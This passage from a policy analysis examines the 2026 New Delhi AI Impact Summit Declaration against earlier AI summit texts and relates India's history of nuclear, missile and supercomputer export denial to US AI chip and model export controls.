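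- **Economic growth and social good:** the Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another.
- **Secure and trusted AI:** the Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of tools, benchmarks and good practice, with a guidance note.
- **Science:** a network linking AI research institutions.
- **Access for social empowerment:** a platform for exchanging lessons about adopting AI.
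- **Human capital:** principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development.
- **Resilience, innovation and efficiency:** principles for energy-efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure.

The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in this short text. In six places the signatories "take note" of an initiative, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging it without promising to support it. Like "safety", the words "risk" and "frontier" do not appear. The section on secure and trusted AI comes closest to addressing safety, but it contains no threshold, required test or named danger. The signatories say that it "remains important" to understand the "potential security aspects" better, which is vaguer than what many of the same governments had agreed in Seoul 21 months earlier.

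The development claim has more support in the headings than in the commitments. Governments recognised the importance of making AI resources cheaper and easier to get, but none of them promised processors, funding or computing time. The Charter, the natural place for such a promise, is voluntary, and only 25 countries and organisations endorsed it, according to Nidhi Singh in Singh and colleagues. Vaishnaw told reporters that the democratising of AI resources had been "accepted by all" (The Week, *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The governments that endorsed the Declaration did accept that aim, but most of them did not join the Charter, which is the framework for acting on it.

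The number of endorsers has gradually risen. Vaishnaw announced 88 on 21 February, which Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) breaks down into 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later, and in March the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) gave the total as 91. The foreign ministry lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN agency), for a total of 92. Some commentators give the total as 92 countries because they count the two organisations as countries.

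India also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by companies. Thirteen developers signed, according to Nidhi Singh. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon from the United States, and Sarvam AI and BharatGen from India. The companies agreed to publish anonymised figures on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to improve how they test their models in underrepresented languages and cultures. According to a PTI report published by DT Next, Vaishnaw presented the commitments as a contribution to a "Global South-led perspective on AI governance".

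The second promise may have some safety value, because safeguards that work in English can fail in languages with less training data. Neither promise requires a company to withhold a model, whereas the Seoul commitments did, at least on paper. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, that having any commitments was a good sign and that he hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

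Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, was harsher, dismissing the Declaration as "another round of generic voluntary promises" in Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. She argued that Washington's endorsement showed that the agenda had the industry's approval and would not do much for the public. Nolan's criticism should trouble India more, since it concerns India's own priorities. She says the Declaration sidesteps the fact that a few economies and corporations hold the computing power, data and know-how. By her figures, the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

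### The texts compared

| Text | Severe or catastrophic risk | Thresholds or testing | Duties on companies | Access to computing | Sovereignty | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes, "catastrophic" harm | Testing, but no thresholds | A "particularly strong responsibility", not binding | No, only capacity building | No, only "national circumstances" | 28 countries and the EU, including India, China and the US |
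| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | No, only a "broad range of risks" | Cooperation on testing, in the annex | A "particular responsibility", not binding | No | No | 10 countries and the EU; **India did not sign** |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | Yes, from weapons and loss of oversight | Both | A "particular responsibility", not binding | Access to "AI-related resources" in general | No | 27 countries and the EU, including India and the US; not China |
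| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | No | Nothing new | Through a voluntary platform | No, but countries should own their strategies | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union, including India and China; the US and Britain refused |
| Summit Declaration, February 2026 | No | Shared benchmarks, but no thresholds | None; "industry-led voluntary measures" | Called important, not promised | Yes | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including India, China, Russia, the US and Britain |

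The biggest loss of safety content came between Seoul and Paris, before India took over as host, when the passages on severe risks, thresholds and testing disappeared from the main text. India's Declaration removed what remained, mainly the word "safety" and the acknowledgement of the earlier summits, and added a brief reference to national sovereignty. That reference does not rule out any kind of limit, but a government could cite it to refuse foreign testers.

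### Why the content changed

One explanation is that India wanted this result. Bharadwaj writes that before the summit, India shifted its focus from frontier AI and its risks to practical uses and the views of the Global South. The government was open about its agenda, and NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision* (2026) notes that the outcome closely matched the plans the broadcaster had reported beforehand. India set seven themes, only one of them concerned with safety, so it could expect a declaration with roughly the same balance.

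The other explanation is that Washington's preferences shaped the text, and the wording offers some support for this. India's working group on the subject was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the corresponding section of the Declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". Another group dealt with "inclusion", and its section is headed "Access". The Declaration also omits the words "equitable", "inclusive", "sustainable" and "human rights", and doesn't mention climate or the United Nations. Indian officials like several of these terms. An official summary reproduced in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* says the signatories want benefits to be "equitably shared", but the Declaration itself says only "shared". IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* reported that, on the day the companies made their promises, Vaishnaw called for collective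 solutions to AI's risks and for "human safety and dignity" at the heart of AI, though the Declaration uses neither "safety" nor "dignity".

The Trump administration objects to nearly all of this vocabulary. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) complained that "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" became excuses for bureaucracy. He accused the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance of maintaining a "general atmosphere of fear". Washington refused to sign the Paris statement, which included environmental commitments and an endorsement of the UN dialogue. The New Delhi text has neither. India also dropped "inclusion" from one of its own themes, presumably because someone else disliked the word.

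This evidence is circumstantial, and the timing complicates it slightly. A Council of the European Union paper, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), went to member states on 10 February, six days before the summit opened. It contains a draft that differs from the final text only in minor spelling and grammar, so any concession to Washington came before the delegates reached New Delhi. The paper describes the draft as revised, so comparing it with the earlier version might settle who asked for which changes.

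The draft also helps to explain why the Declaration, due on Friday 20 February, came out late on Saturday. Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026) reported that Vaishnaw said on the Friday that more than 70 governments and organisations had signed and that he hoped to pass 80. The wording was already fixed, so the extra day was probably spent collecting signatures. The total rose to 88, which suggests that the organisers cared a lot about the number.

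Both explanations seem partly right. France and India dropped the substance of the Seoul statement in Paris, before India chaired a summit alone. The remaining vocabulary was probably dropped to satisfy Washington, and India does not seem to have resisted very hard, since its interest lay in the other six themes.

### Did weaker content buy wider support?

Most of the new signatories had never turned down a stronger text. A text about catastrophic harm drew 28 countries and one without the word "risk" drew 90, but those totals don't show that the softer wording won countries over. Sixty-two of the 90 had signed neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul Ministerial Statement, and few of them were invited to the small meetings that produced those texts. Bhutan and Paraguay might well have signed a text with a paragraph on dangerous capabilities if asked.

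The 28 countries that were at Bletchley are a better test. All but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the Summit Declaration, so weakening the text did not keep them all. Nigeria's absence is awkward for a document meant to represent the Global South, and South Africa, Pakistan and Malaysia did not endorse it either. China had accepted the word "catastrophic" in 2023 and signed in Paris, so there is little reason to think it needed a softer text in 2026. It signed in New Delhi even though one participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* found Chinese attendance "almost nonexistent", because the summit overlapped with the Chinese New Year.

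Britain's endorsement of the Indian text is hard to explain. Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement partly because it said too little about national security, and the Indian text has a heading on security but hardly more substance. The heading may have been enough, and Britain may also have found it easier to sign when the United States was also signing.

That leaves the United States as the one country whose support plausibly depended on weaker content. Its signature has some worth, because an agreement on frontier AI can do little without the country where most of the leading developers are. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) treats the endorsement as noteworthy for an administration that has withdrawn from several multilateral organisations. Yet Kratsios told the same summit that caring about AI for one's own people did not mean joining international efforts that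 were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". The Declaration sacrifices no self-determination, so by his test it seems symbolic.

Kratsios also made a version of the containment objection. He said that a policy focus on safety and "speculative risks" entrenches the companies that already lead and "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy". Developing countries usually direct this argument at Washington, but here a White House official made it on their behalf. As a remedy, he proposed that they buy American hardware and software, and he offered loans and volunteers to help install it. That would not satisfy anyone who thinks American dominance is the problem.

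This matters for the amplifier reading, in which reluctant governments borrow India's reasons for refusing limits. The most powerful of those governments came to New Delhi already making the same argument. India provided the venue and a sympathetic audience, and its own text did not contradict that argument.

### India and the International AI Safety Report

India has engaged more steadily with the summits' scientific work. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the *International AI Safety Report*, which began at Bletchley. In Seoul, India and the other ministerial signatories resolved to work together on future editions. India also named Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, to the panel that advised on the first full edition.

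The second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026, with a foreword in which Vaishnaw highlighted capability thresholds. The revised draft of the Declaration that was circulating in Brussels a week later contained no thresholds. Bengio presented the report in New Delhi during the summit, but the final Declaration does not mention it, whereas the ministers in Seoul had noted an interim version.

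Vaishnaw could write the foreword without anyone's agreement, but the Declaration had to be acceptable to dozens of governments, including one that disliked the whole subject. The foreword is therefore probably better evidence of what he finds reasonable. The Declaration, which does not include thresholds, is better evidence of what he was ready to argue for when doing so might lose a signatory.

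### What India could have done as host

India could have kept "safety" and "inclusion" in the text and accepted that the United States would not sign, as France had. The Declaration would have read better but contained no more obligations. Doing so would also have embarrassed the Americans in the week that India joined Pax Silica and was courting investment from American companies. India had good reasons to avoid a quarrel over two words, and the bargaining reading implies that it would do so.

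A more useful option was a separate text for willing countries. India had already used this method for its own priority, diffusion, with a Charter that has 25 endorsers and did not need all 92. It could have offered a similar voluntary document on thresholds that took up the plan from Seoul. More than twenty countries, not counting India and the United States, had both signed that plan and endorsed the Summit Declaration. Countries could have joined without giving up the main text. The United States would have found it harder to veto a document it was not asked to sign, though the document might still have annoyed Washington.

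India had the most freedom over the company commitments. Seven of the signatories listed in The Asia Group's *The big picture India's AI trajectory from consensus to capability* had made the safety promises in Seoul: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere. India could have asked them to report publicly on whether they had set their thresholds and what would happen if a model crossed one. That request would have added no new obligation and needed no foreign government's consent, so neither France nor the United States can be blamed for India's decision not to make it. India instead asked for usage data and better testing in neglected languages, both of which serve its own needs.

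These omissions do not bind India in the future. Finland and Norway endorsed the Summit Declaration and still issued the Call for Control seven months later. Nidhi Singh expects the turn towards development to be difficult to reverse at the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. But Switzerland was among the countries whose ministers planned in Seoul to propose thresholds, and India could reasonably ask the Swiss what became of that plan.

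## India's experience of nuclear, missile and computer export controls, and its use in the AI debate

Indian commentators take much of their language about limits on AI from an older dispute over nuclear weapons. For decades after 1974, foreign governments refused to sell India nuclear fuel, powerful computers and rocket technology. Indians usually call this technology denial, and many conclude from it that rules made in the name of safety can shut their country out for a generation. But by 2018 India had joined three of the four main export-control groups, and its diplomats now defend some of the controls their predecessors condemned.

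### A treaty with a cut-off date

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as a country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member must renounce nuclear weapons and accept international inspections. In return, these members are promised access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

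Five countries had tested a nuclear weapon by the Non-Proliferation Treaty's deadline. One was China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb in 1964. By signing, India would have renounced weapons that its rival could keep. India had called in 1965 for a treaty that treated all countries alike, and had sought security guarantees from other countries without success. In 1968 it decided not to sign.

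Almost every developing country other than India eventually joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Graham and Shaw (1998) link the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 to concern that more nuclear-armed states would harm international security. Thomas Graham had worked for the extension on behalf of the US government. A country with no prospect of building a bomb could reasonably prefer an unequal treaty to having a nuclear-armed neighbour. India's refusal to join is therefore a poor guide to how the Global South would respond to an unequal rule on AI.

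### The 1974 test and the suppliers' response

India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974 at Pokhran, in Rajasthan, and described the test as peaceful. Canada had supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied its heavy water, both for peaceful purposes. Canada then broke off nuclear cooperation with India. In 1975 the main exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, began the meetings that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group is a supplier regime, in which exporting states agree which sensitive goods to withhold from which countries, and the countries they refuse have no vote.

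The reasons for the test were partly domestic. In his history *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999), George Perkovich attributes much of the decision to a small group of scientists who wanted to prove what they could do, and to the political troubles of the prime minister, Indira Gandhi. Indian accounts of technology denial tend to start with the suppliers' reaction and cover the test itself only briefly.

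The dispute over fuel for Tarapur, a power station near Mumbai with two American-built reactors, had a greater effect. In a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply enriched uranium for 30 years. In 1978 Congress passed a law against nuclear exports to any country that did not open all its nuclear sites to inspectors. India refused and argued that a new American law could not cancel an existing agreement. President Jimmy Carter approved a further shipment in 1980 over strong opposition in Congress, and in 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. The reactors kept running, but Indian officials had learned that a foreign supplier might not keep its promise if its legislature changed the law.

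In *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), Arindam Goswami of the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, writes that nuclear suppliers' restrictions forced India to learn for itself how to enrich uranium, produce heavy water, design reactors and make fuel. This took decades and diverted money from other development. He nevertheless judges that the restrictions failed, because India ended up with both a weapons programme and a civilian one. The restrictions did not stop India from building a bomb, but nuclear power still provides only about 3% of the country's electricity, so they may have harmed the civilian programme more than the military one.

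The Soviet Union was a founding member of the suppliers' group, contrary to Goswami's account, which also credits help from Russia at times when it was outside the group. In 1988, the Soviet Union agreed to build two large reactors in India, four years before the group made full inspections a condition of sale. India gained more from a friendly member than from suppliers outside the group.

### Supercomputers and rocket engines

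In the mid-1980s India asked to buy a supercomputer from the American company Cray for its leading science institute. American officials worried that Indian weapons designers would use the machine, or that its secrets would reach the Soviet Union. In 1987 the United States offered a less powerful model, for weather forecasting only. India bought it, and then founded a state laboratory, the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, to build its own machines. It completed the first, PARAM 8000, in 1991.

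PARAM is the episode closest to AI, and politicians and columnists often cite it as proof that being denied technology makes India stronger. The laboratory's engineers found a clever way around the refusal by linking many small processors instead of copying Cray's few large ones, but they bought those processors from a British company, so India still relied on foreign chips. The United States tightened computer exports again after India's nuclear tests of 1998, and in 2015 India started a National Supercomputing Mission. By Goswami's figures, the country has deployed 37 machines with about 50% Indian content, and one of them, AIRAWAT, which runs on Nvidia processors, has ranked 75th in the world.

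The space programme had a similar experience. In 1987 the United States and six allies founded the Missile Technology Control Regime to restrict exports of rocket technology. Four years later India's space agency, ISRO, agreed to buy cryogenic engines from the Soviet Union, along with the technology to make them. These engines burn hydrogen and oxygen stored as liquids at very low temperatures, and can lift heavy satellites. The United States said that the deal broke the regime's rules, and in 1992 it imposed sanctions on ISRO and the seller, which was by then Russian. Indian engineers replied that the engines were impractical for missiles because the fuel takes so long to load. Russia gave in the next year, selling India complete engines but withholding the technology. ISRO did not successfully fly its own cryogenic engine until January 2014.

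ISRO now sells cheap launches to foreign customers, and Goswami treats this as a case of denial leading to innovation. That may be right, but the innovation took more than twenty years, and India could use a working Russian engine in the meantime. The engines ISRO wanted in 1991 were also still useful in 2014, whereas an AI model that old would be obsolete.

### The 1998 tests and "nuclear apartheid"

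India tested five more devices on 11 and 13 May 1998 and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. The United States cut off most aid and military sales, and restricted exports to about 200 Indian organisations. It lifted most of the sanctions in 2001.

*Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Jaswant Singh, 1998) put India's case to American readers in the magazine Foreign Affairs. Singh was then a senior adviser to the prime minister and soon became foreign minister. He wrote that every country's security interests are equal and legitimate. He argued that the five recognised nuclear powers treat nuclear weapons as essential to their own security and extend their protection to allies across most of the northern hemisphere, while telling India to do without. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a fixed term of 25 years, so its members could at least call this inequality temporary, but they made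 it permanent in 1995 by extending the treaty indefinitely.

Singh was even angrier about the 1996 test-ban treaty. The nuclear powers had agreed to stop testing only after they had carried out more than 2,000 explosions. They then added a clause that prevented the treaty from taking effect until 44 named countries, including India, had joined. India had already refused to join, and was now accused of holding up everyone else. Singh described these separate standards of security as "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

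Singh's description of the inequality is hard to dispute. It is much less clear that testing made India safer, since Pakistan tested its own weapons the same month. An Indian critic argued in Himal's *India doomsday clock* that relations with China and Bangladesh had been improving, that the nuclear threat to India had fallen, and that talk of an "anti-imperialist" bomb was an excuse. Historians also cite the ideology of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party and its hopes of electoral gain. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* describes a wider consensus among Indian leaders and a public desire for international recognition, strong enough that another government might have tested too. Singh denied any electoral motive, arguing that one small explosion would have satisfied the voters. That is a fair reply on elections, but it does not address the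 desire for recognition.

If the grievance was only one of several causes in 1998, an Indian minister who raises it in an argument about AI may also have other reasons for his position.

The essay is less defiant than its title. Singh announced a voluntary halt to testing and offered to negotiate a ban on making new bomb material. He wrote that India already accepted the substance of the test ban and that only the signature was missing, though India has still not signed. Soon after the tests, he began two years of talks with the American diplomat Strobe Talbott, whose *Engaging India* (Brookings, 2016) traces the tests to long-standing differences over rules. India's government was refusing the regime while looking for a way into it.

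### From target to member

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would try to reopen civilian nuclear trade with India. India promised to separate its civilian and military sites, put 14 of its 22 power reactors under international inspection, continue its moratorium on nuclear testing, and bring its export rules into line with those of the supplier groups. Congress changed American law, and on 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its ban, though India had kept its weapons and had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Singh's communist allies withdrew their support because they thought the deal tied India too closely to Washington, and his government narrowly survived.

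The Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption let India trade but gave it no vote in the group's decisions. In 2011 the group tightened its rules on transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which removed part of what India thought it had won. India wanted membership, and it joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods in 2017, and the Australia Group on chemical and biological materials in 2018. China belongs to none of these three, but it is a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where any member can block a new one. India applied to that group in 2016 and is still not a member. China has insisted since then that new members must have signed the treaty, or that the group must first agree on criteria for all non-signatories, which would also help Pakistan.

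Membership has changed what India defends. In 2021 China proposed a UN resolution on the peaceful uses of technology, which a General Assembly committee approved by 75 votes to 55, with 43 abstentions, according to the United Nations. When China brought a new version the next year, its delegate complained of unreasonable restrictions on developing countries' access to technology, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Considers Constraints on Dual-Use Technology Exports*. Indian delegates had made similar complaints since the 1970s, but India abstained. *India's Explanation of Vote* (2022), from the Permanent Mission of India to the UN, says that cooperation helps developing countries, but that treaties against weapons of mass destruction require controls on transfers, and that the resolution's sponsors have such controls themselves. "Undue tinkering with this balance may be fraught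 with risks," the Indian diplomat said. India abstained again two years later, and the Permanent Mission's *India's Explanations of Vote* (2024) repeats the warning.

The abstentions are important evidence against the amplifier reading. India could have supported China's general version of the containment objection, which already had a majority behind it, without harming its position in AI policy, but it chose not to. India may have been unwilling to help China, which was keeping it out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Even so, a government that saw every export control as another act of denial would have found it hard to abstain, let alone defend the present balance.

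India now also has a small say over future controls. Goswami notes that Wassenaar works by consensus, so any member can block an addition to its lists, and that this has made it harder to add items such as surveillance software. Exporters would need India's consent to add a category of AI software to the Wassenaar list.

Relations with Washington have continued to improve, but unevenly. The White House's *The United States and India Committed to Strengthening Strategic Technology Partnership* (2025) announced on 6 January 2025 that changes to American policy under the missile regime would allow more licences and joint development in space technology. A week later, the same administration published export rules for AI chips that left India outside the most trusted tier.

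### Two lessons for an AI agreement

Indians draw two main lessons from this history. One is to refuse any regime that gives some countries rights it denies to others. The other is to hold out, build the technology anyway, and wait for an offer of admission on special terms.

A government that followed the first lesson would reject an AI agreement that listed licensed countries or exempted models built before a certain date, but it might still accept a strict agreement if its rules applied equally to every country. Jaswant Singh wrote that India was an original party to the conventions against chemical and biological weapons because those treaties apply the same rules to everyone. India declared a stock of mustard gas in 1997 and had destroyed it, under international inspection, by 2009. A comparable AI agreement would set a single ceiling or test for American, Chinese and Indian developers,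 with inspectors from many countries. An Indian delegate could not oppose such an agreement on the principle India invoked in 1968.

Holding out is riskier. It worked in the nuclear case because India had already built the weapons the regime was meant to prevent, and because Washington wanted a strong partner against China. India has no frontier AI model to bargain with, though it has a large market. It also waited 34 years between its first nuclear test and the exemption, and any AI model it was refused would be out of date long before a similar wait ended.

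A frontier AI agreement would need China as a founding member, and if it worked by consensus, China could block a late applicant, as it has blocked India in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India got into the three other export control regimes partly because China was not a member. On this evidence, India would be better off joining an AI agreement at the start and negotiating the terms from inside. Xavier writes that India "used to" complain about being excluded from rule-making, which is consistent with India now expecting to take part.

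Special terms for India would also do little for other countries. The 2008 exemption covered only India, which did not ask the suppliers to extend it to Pakistan. For the bridge reading to hold, India would have to win rules that Kenya or Indonesia can use too.

### Who invokes the history, and when

If the memory of denial drives Indian AI policy, officials should mention it when they discuss AI, especially when Washington imposes a new control. Columnists do mention it. In June 2026, days after a US order led Anthropic to withdraw two AI models, a think-tank director wrote in the Deccan Herald that the episode was "déjà vu" for India, and recalled the 1974 test and the export-control groups that followed. Kapoor and Zutshi responded to the same cut-off by citing the nuclear programme as proof that denial had changed India's path but not the outcome.

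Officials responded to the June order differently. Abhay Karandikar, a member of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, said that it showed the need for self-reliance, according to PSU Watch's *US AI export controls wake up call for India to be self-reliant*. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, spoke to reporters in Washington about two weeks after the order. In ETV Bharat's *Assured That Access To AI Tech Once Provided Will Not Be Cut-Off* (2026), he recommended having three or four trusted suppliers of each technology and described the American concern about misuse without complaint. Neither official mentioned nuclear technology. Krishnan also reported a US assurance that access, once given, would continue, though India's experience with Tarapur may be a reason to seek that assurance in writing.

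The pattern is similar on other occasions. After the chip tiers of January 2025, a government reply to a parliamentary question praised home-built supercomputers as a way to reduce imports (Rajya Sabha, 2025). At the New Delhi summit, Modi compared AI with nuclear power, but only to say that both can do great harm or great good (PMINDIA, *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). He came closest to a complaint when he criticised countries and companies that treat AI as a "strategic asset" and develop it in secret, but he did not mention 1974 to the foreign leaders in the audience.

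The table compares these statements with three US measures: the October 2022 chip rules aimed at China, the January 2025 chip tiers and the June 2026 model order.

| Date | Speaker | Latest of the three measures | Use of the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Jaishankar, quoted by Telangana Today | Seven weeks earlier | Lists nuclear technology, space, the internet and AI as forces in geopolitics |
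| February 2025 | Government reply to parliament | Under four weeks earlier | Presents home-built supercomputers as a cut in imports |
| February 2026 | Modi | 13 months earlier | Nuclear power as a force for good or harm |
| June 2026 | Karandikar | About a week earlier | None |
| June 2026 | Krishnan | About two weeks earlier | None |
| June 2026 | Columnist in the Deccan Herald | About a week earlier | The 1974 test and the supplier groups |
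| September 2026 | Columnist C. Raja Mohan | Three months earlier | The unequal nuclear order |
| October 2026 | Vaishnaw | Four months earlier | The nuclear industry as a model for shared rules |
| December 2026 | Jaishankar | Almost six months earlier | Strict US export controls on India |

Jaishankar was the only one of the officials to recall India's own experience of denial. He did so almost six months after the June order, to explain how far relations with Washington had come. These statements are few, and officials who need export licences have a reason to be polite in public and may be much blunter in private. But the record does not fit the idea that the government would raise the past whenever it wanted a concession, since June 2026 was an obvious time to do so.

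The history may matter more to the people around the government. In *Impact of Technology on Foreign Policy with Special Focus on India*, Nalin Surie, a retired ambassador, goes back further than 1974, to the colonial rulers who weakened Indian industry so that it could not compete with England's. Many of the officials who advise ministers today trained under Surie's generation. They could distrust foreign controls for these reasons without saying so in a speech on AI.

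Raja Mohan makes the most careful use of the nuclear comparison in *AI is now a great-power game. That poses a test for India*, written two days before the September 2026 meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. He would welcome an agreement between the United States and China if it made AI less dangerous, but he worries that their talks on stability could grow into an effort to set rules for everyone else, with discriminatory controls on technology, as happened in the nuclear order. He takes some comfort from their rivalry, which could limit their collusion and give India room to bargain.

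The nuclear precedent is less comforting. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together during the Cold War, and both later helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their rivalry was far more dangerous than today's, yet they still agreed to keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The rivalry did help India in another way, because the Soviet Union kept selling it weapons and reactors. India's distrust of China makes a similar arrangement with Beijing over AI unlikely.

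### Where the comparison breaks down

The first difference is that software can be copied. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, anyone with enough computing power can run it and no government can take it back, whereas reactor fuel runs out. But if developers keep a model on their own computers, they can cut off access far faster than a supplier could shut down a power station by withholding fuel. The Tarapur reactors kept working throughout the four-year dispute, while users of Anthropic's withdrawn models lost access almost at once. Chips fall between these cases because a buyer keeps the ones it has but may not get the next generation.

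Goswami argues that denying access to technology works less well in fields that change quickly, so controls on AI should fail sooner than controls on nuclear technology did. He is probably right about any fixed level of ability, but the containment objection is about the gap between countries, which need not narrow. He argues more convincingly that governments find it easier to agree on limits for goods with an obvious military use, such as enrichment equipment, than for a technology that hospitals and banks also want.

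The private companies that build frontier AI lose money when their government cuts off a customer. According to the Deccan Herald columnist, India is the second-largest market for Anthropic's Claude models, with 5.8% of use, and Anthropic contested the June order. India therefore has commercial allies in the United States that it mostly lacked in 1978, though they still had to obey the order. Because the order applied to all foreigners, it is a weak example of discrimination against India, whereas suppliers in the 1970s had singled India out.

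No AI agreement has a fixed list of permitted states. The US chip export tiers came closest, but Washington withdrew them in May 2025 before they took effect, according to TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits*. A capability threshold has no cut-off date and applies to any company whose model reaches it, including an Indian one in ten years' time. Diplomats drafting an agreement could easily lose this advantage by exempting models already in use, because Indian lawyers would compare the exemption's date to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off of 1 January 1967.

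Monitoring would also be harder, because instruments around the world can detect a nuclear explosion, but a company may train a dangerous model without outsiders noticing. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* adds that the Cold War hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas governments have no shared definition of an AI incident. The column urges India to help define an incident and a capability threshold before Washington and Beijing do so alone.

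Some Indians want to copy part of the nuclear system for AI. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, a column in The Indian Express, proposes capability thresholds that trigger testing before release and, for the most capable systems only, inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, based on monitoring computing power. India could accept that model more easily than the treaty it rejected in 1968, because it was a founding member of the agency in 1957 and has worked within it ever since, including in the years when nuclear suppliers refused to sell to it.

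## US controls on chips and models, and India's response

In January 2025 the United States set a limit on how many advanced AI chips India could buy, and withdrew it four months later. In June 2026 it barred all foreigners from two of the most capable AI models, and lifted the ban after 18 days. Indian officials said little in public against either control and mostly tried to get better terms for India, first on chips and then on models.

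### The AI Diffusion rule

The US Commerce Department published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion rule, a week before President Joe Biden left office. It sorted the world into three groups. Buyers in 18 close partner countries, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could order advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and about 20 other countries under US arms embargoes could get almost none. India was in the middle group with more than 100 others, including Israel, Poland and Singapore. India was the only member of the Quad outside the top group.

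Each country in the middle group, including India, could import up to 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, between 2025 and 2027. That was roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100, then the standard AI processor, at about 15,800 units each. A government could double its limit by signing a security agreement with Washington, and orders below about 1,700 processors per buyer each year did not count towards the limit.

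The limit would not have constrained India's public programme at first, since the IndiaAI Mission announced an initial batch of about 18,700 processors two weeks later. It would have constrained private plans, because a data centre with 50,000 H100s needs only about 70 megawatts and Indian conglomerates were already discussing centres many times that size.

Companies could exceed the national limit if the US government approved them as trusted operators, but the terms favoured American companies. An approved US cloud company could place up to 7% of its worldwide AI computing in India without using any of India's allowance. An approved Indian company could buy the equivalent of about 320,000 processors over two years. That limit was large but fixed, while the American company's would grow with its business. India could have ended up with plenty of AI data centres, many of them American-owned.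 Of all the American measures, this one comes closest to what the containment objection describes, because it ranked countries by name and tended to preserve the ranking.

The rule also required licences to export the parameters of the largest closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It did not stop Indian customers from using these models over the internet, but in 2026 the US government found another way to cut off users.

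India avoided a public quarrel over the US controls, accepting that they would exist and negotiating over how they would apply to it. When Modi visited Washington in February 2025, he and Donald Trump agreed in a joint statement to draw up a roadmap for building American AI infrastructure in India. They also promised to cooperate on access to processors while keeping the controls needed to protect them.

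The Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Nvidia and other American companies had also lobbied against the rule, so its withdrawal is weak evidence that Indian diplomacy works.

### Pax Silica

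The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to make its members less reliant on China for the materials and equipment needed for AI. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the first members, but India was not. India's opposition Congress party blamed the omission on poor relations between Modi and Trump. The United States invited India in January 2026, and India joined on 20 February, during the New Delhi summit.

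The group's founding declaration is a political statement and is not legally binding. Members agree to cooperate on minerals, chip-making, energy, data centres and AI models, and to look for joint investments, but none promises to sell chips or models to another. They also agree to keep sensitive technology away from "countries of concern", which mainly means China. That could be awkward for India, whose companies like cheap Chinese models.

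India's main gain so far is a regular place in the discussion. At Pax Silica's second summit, in Washington in June 2026, MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, said there was recognition that India should play a much bigger part in the global supply chain, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). That may bring factories in time, but the June order still applied to India and the group's other members, along with everyone else. Just after India joined, The Federal's *India's AI governance guidelines promise ambitious vision, but uneven road ahead* had mentioned a worry that foreigners could weaponise access to AI if India kept relying on their companies without models of its own.

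### Mythos and Project Glasswing

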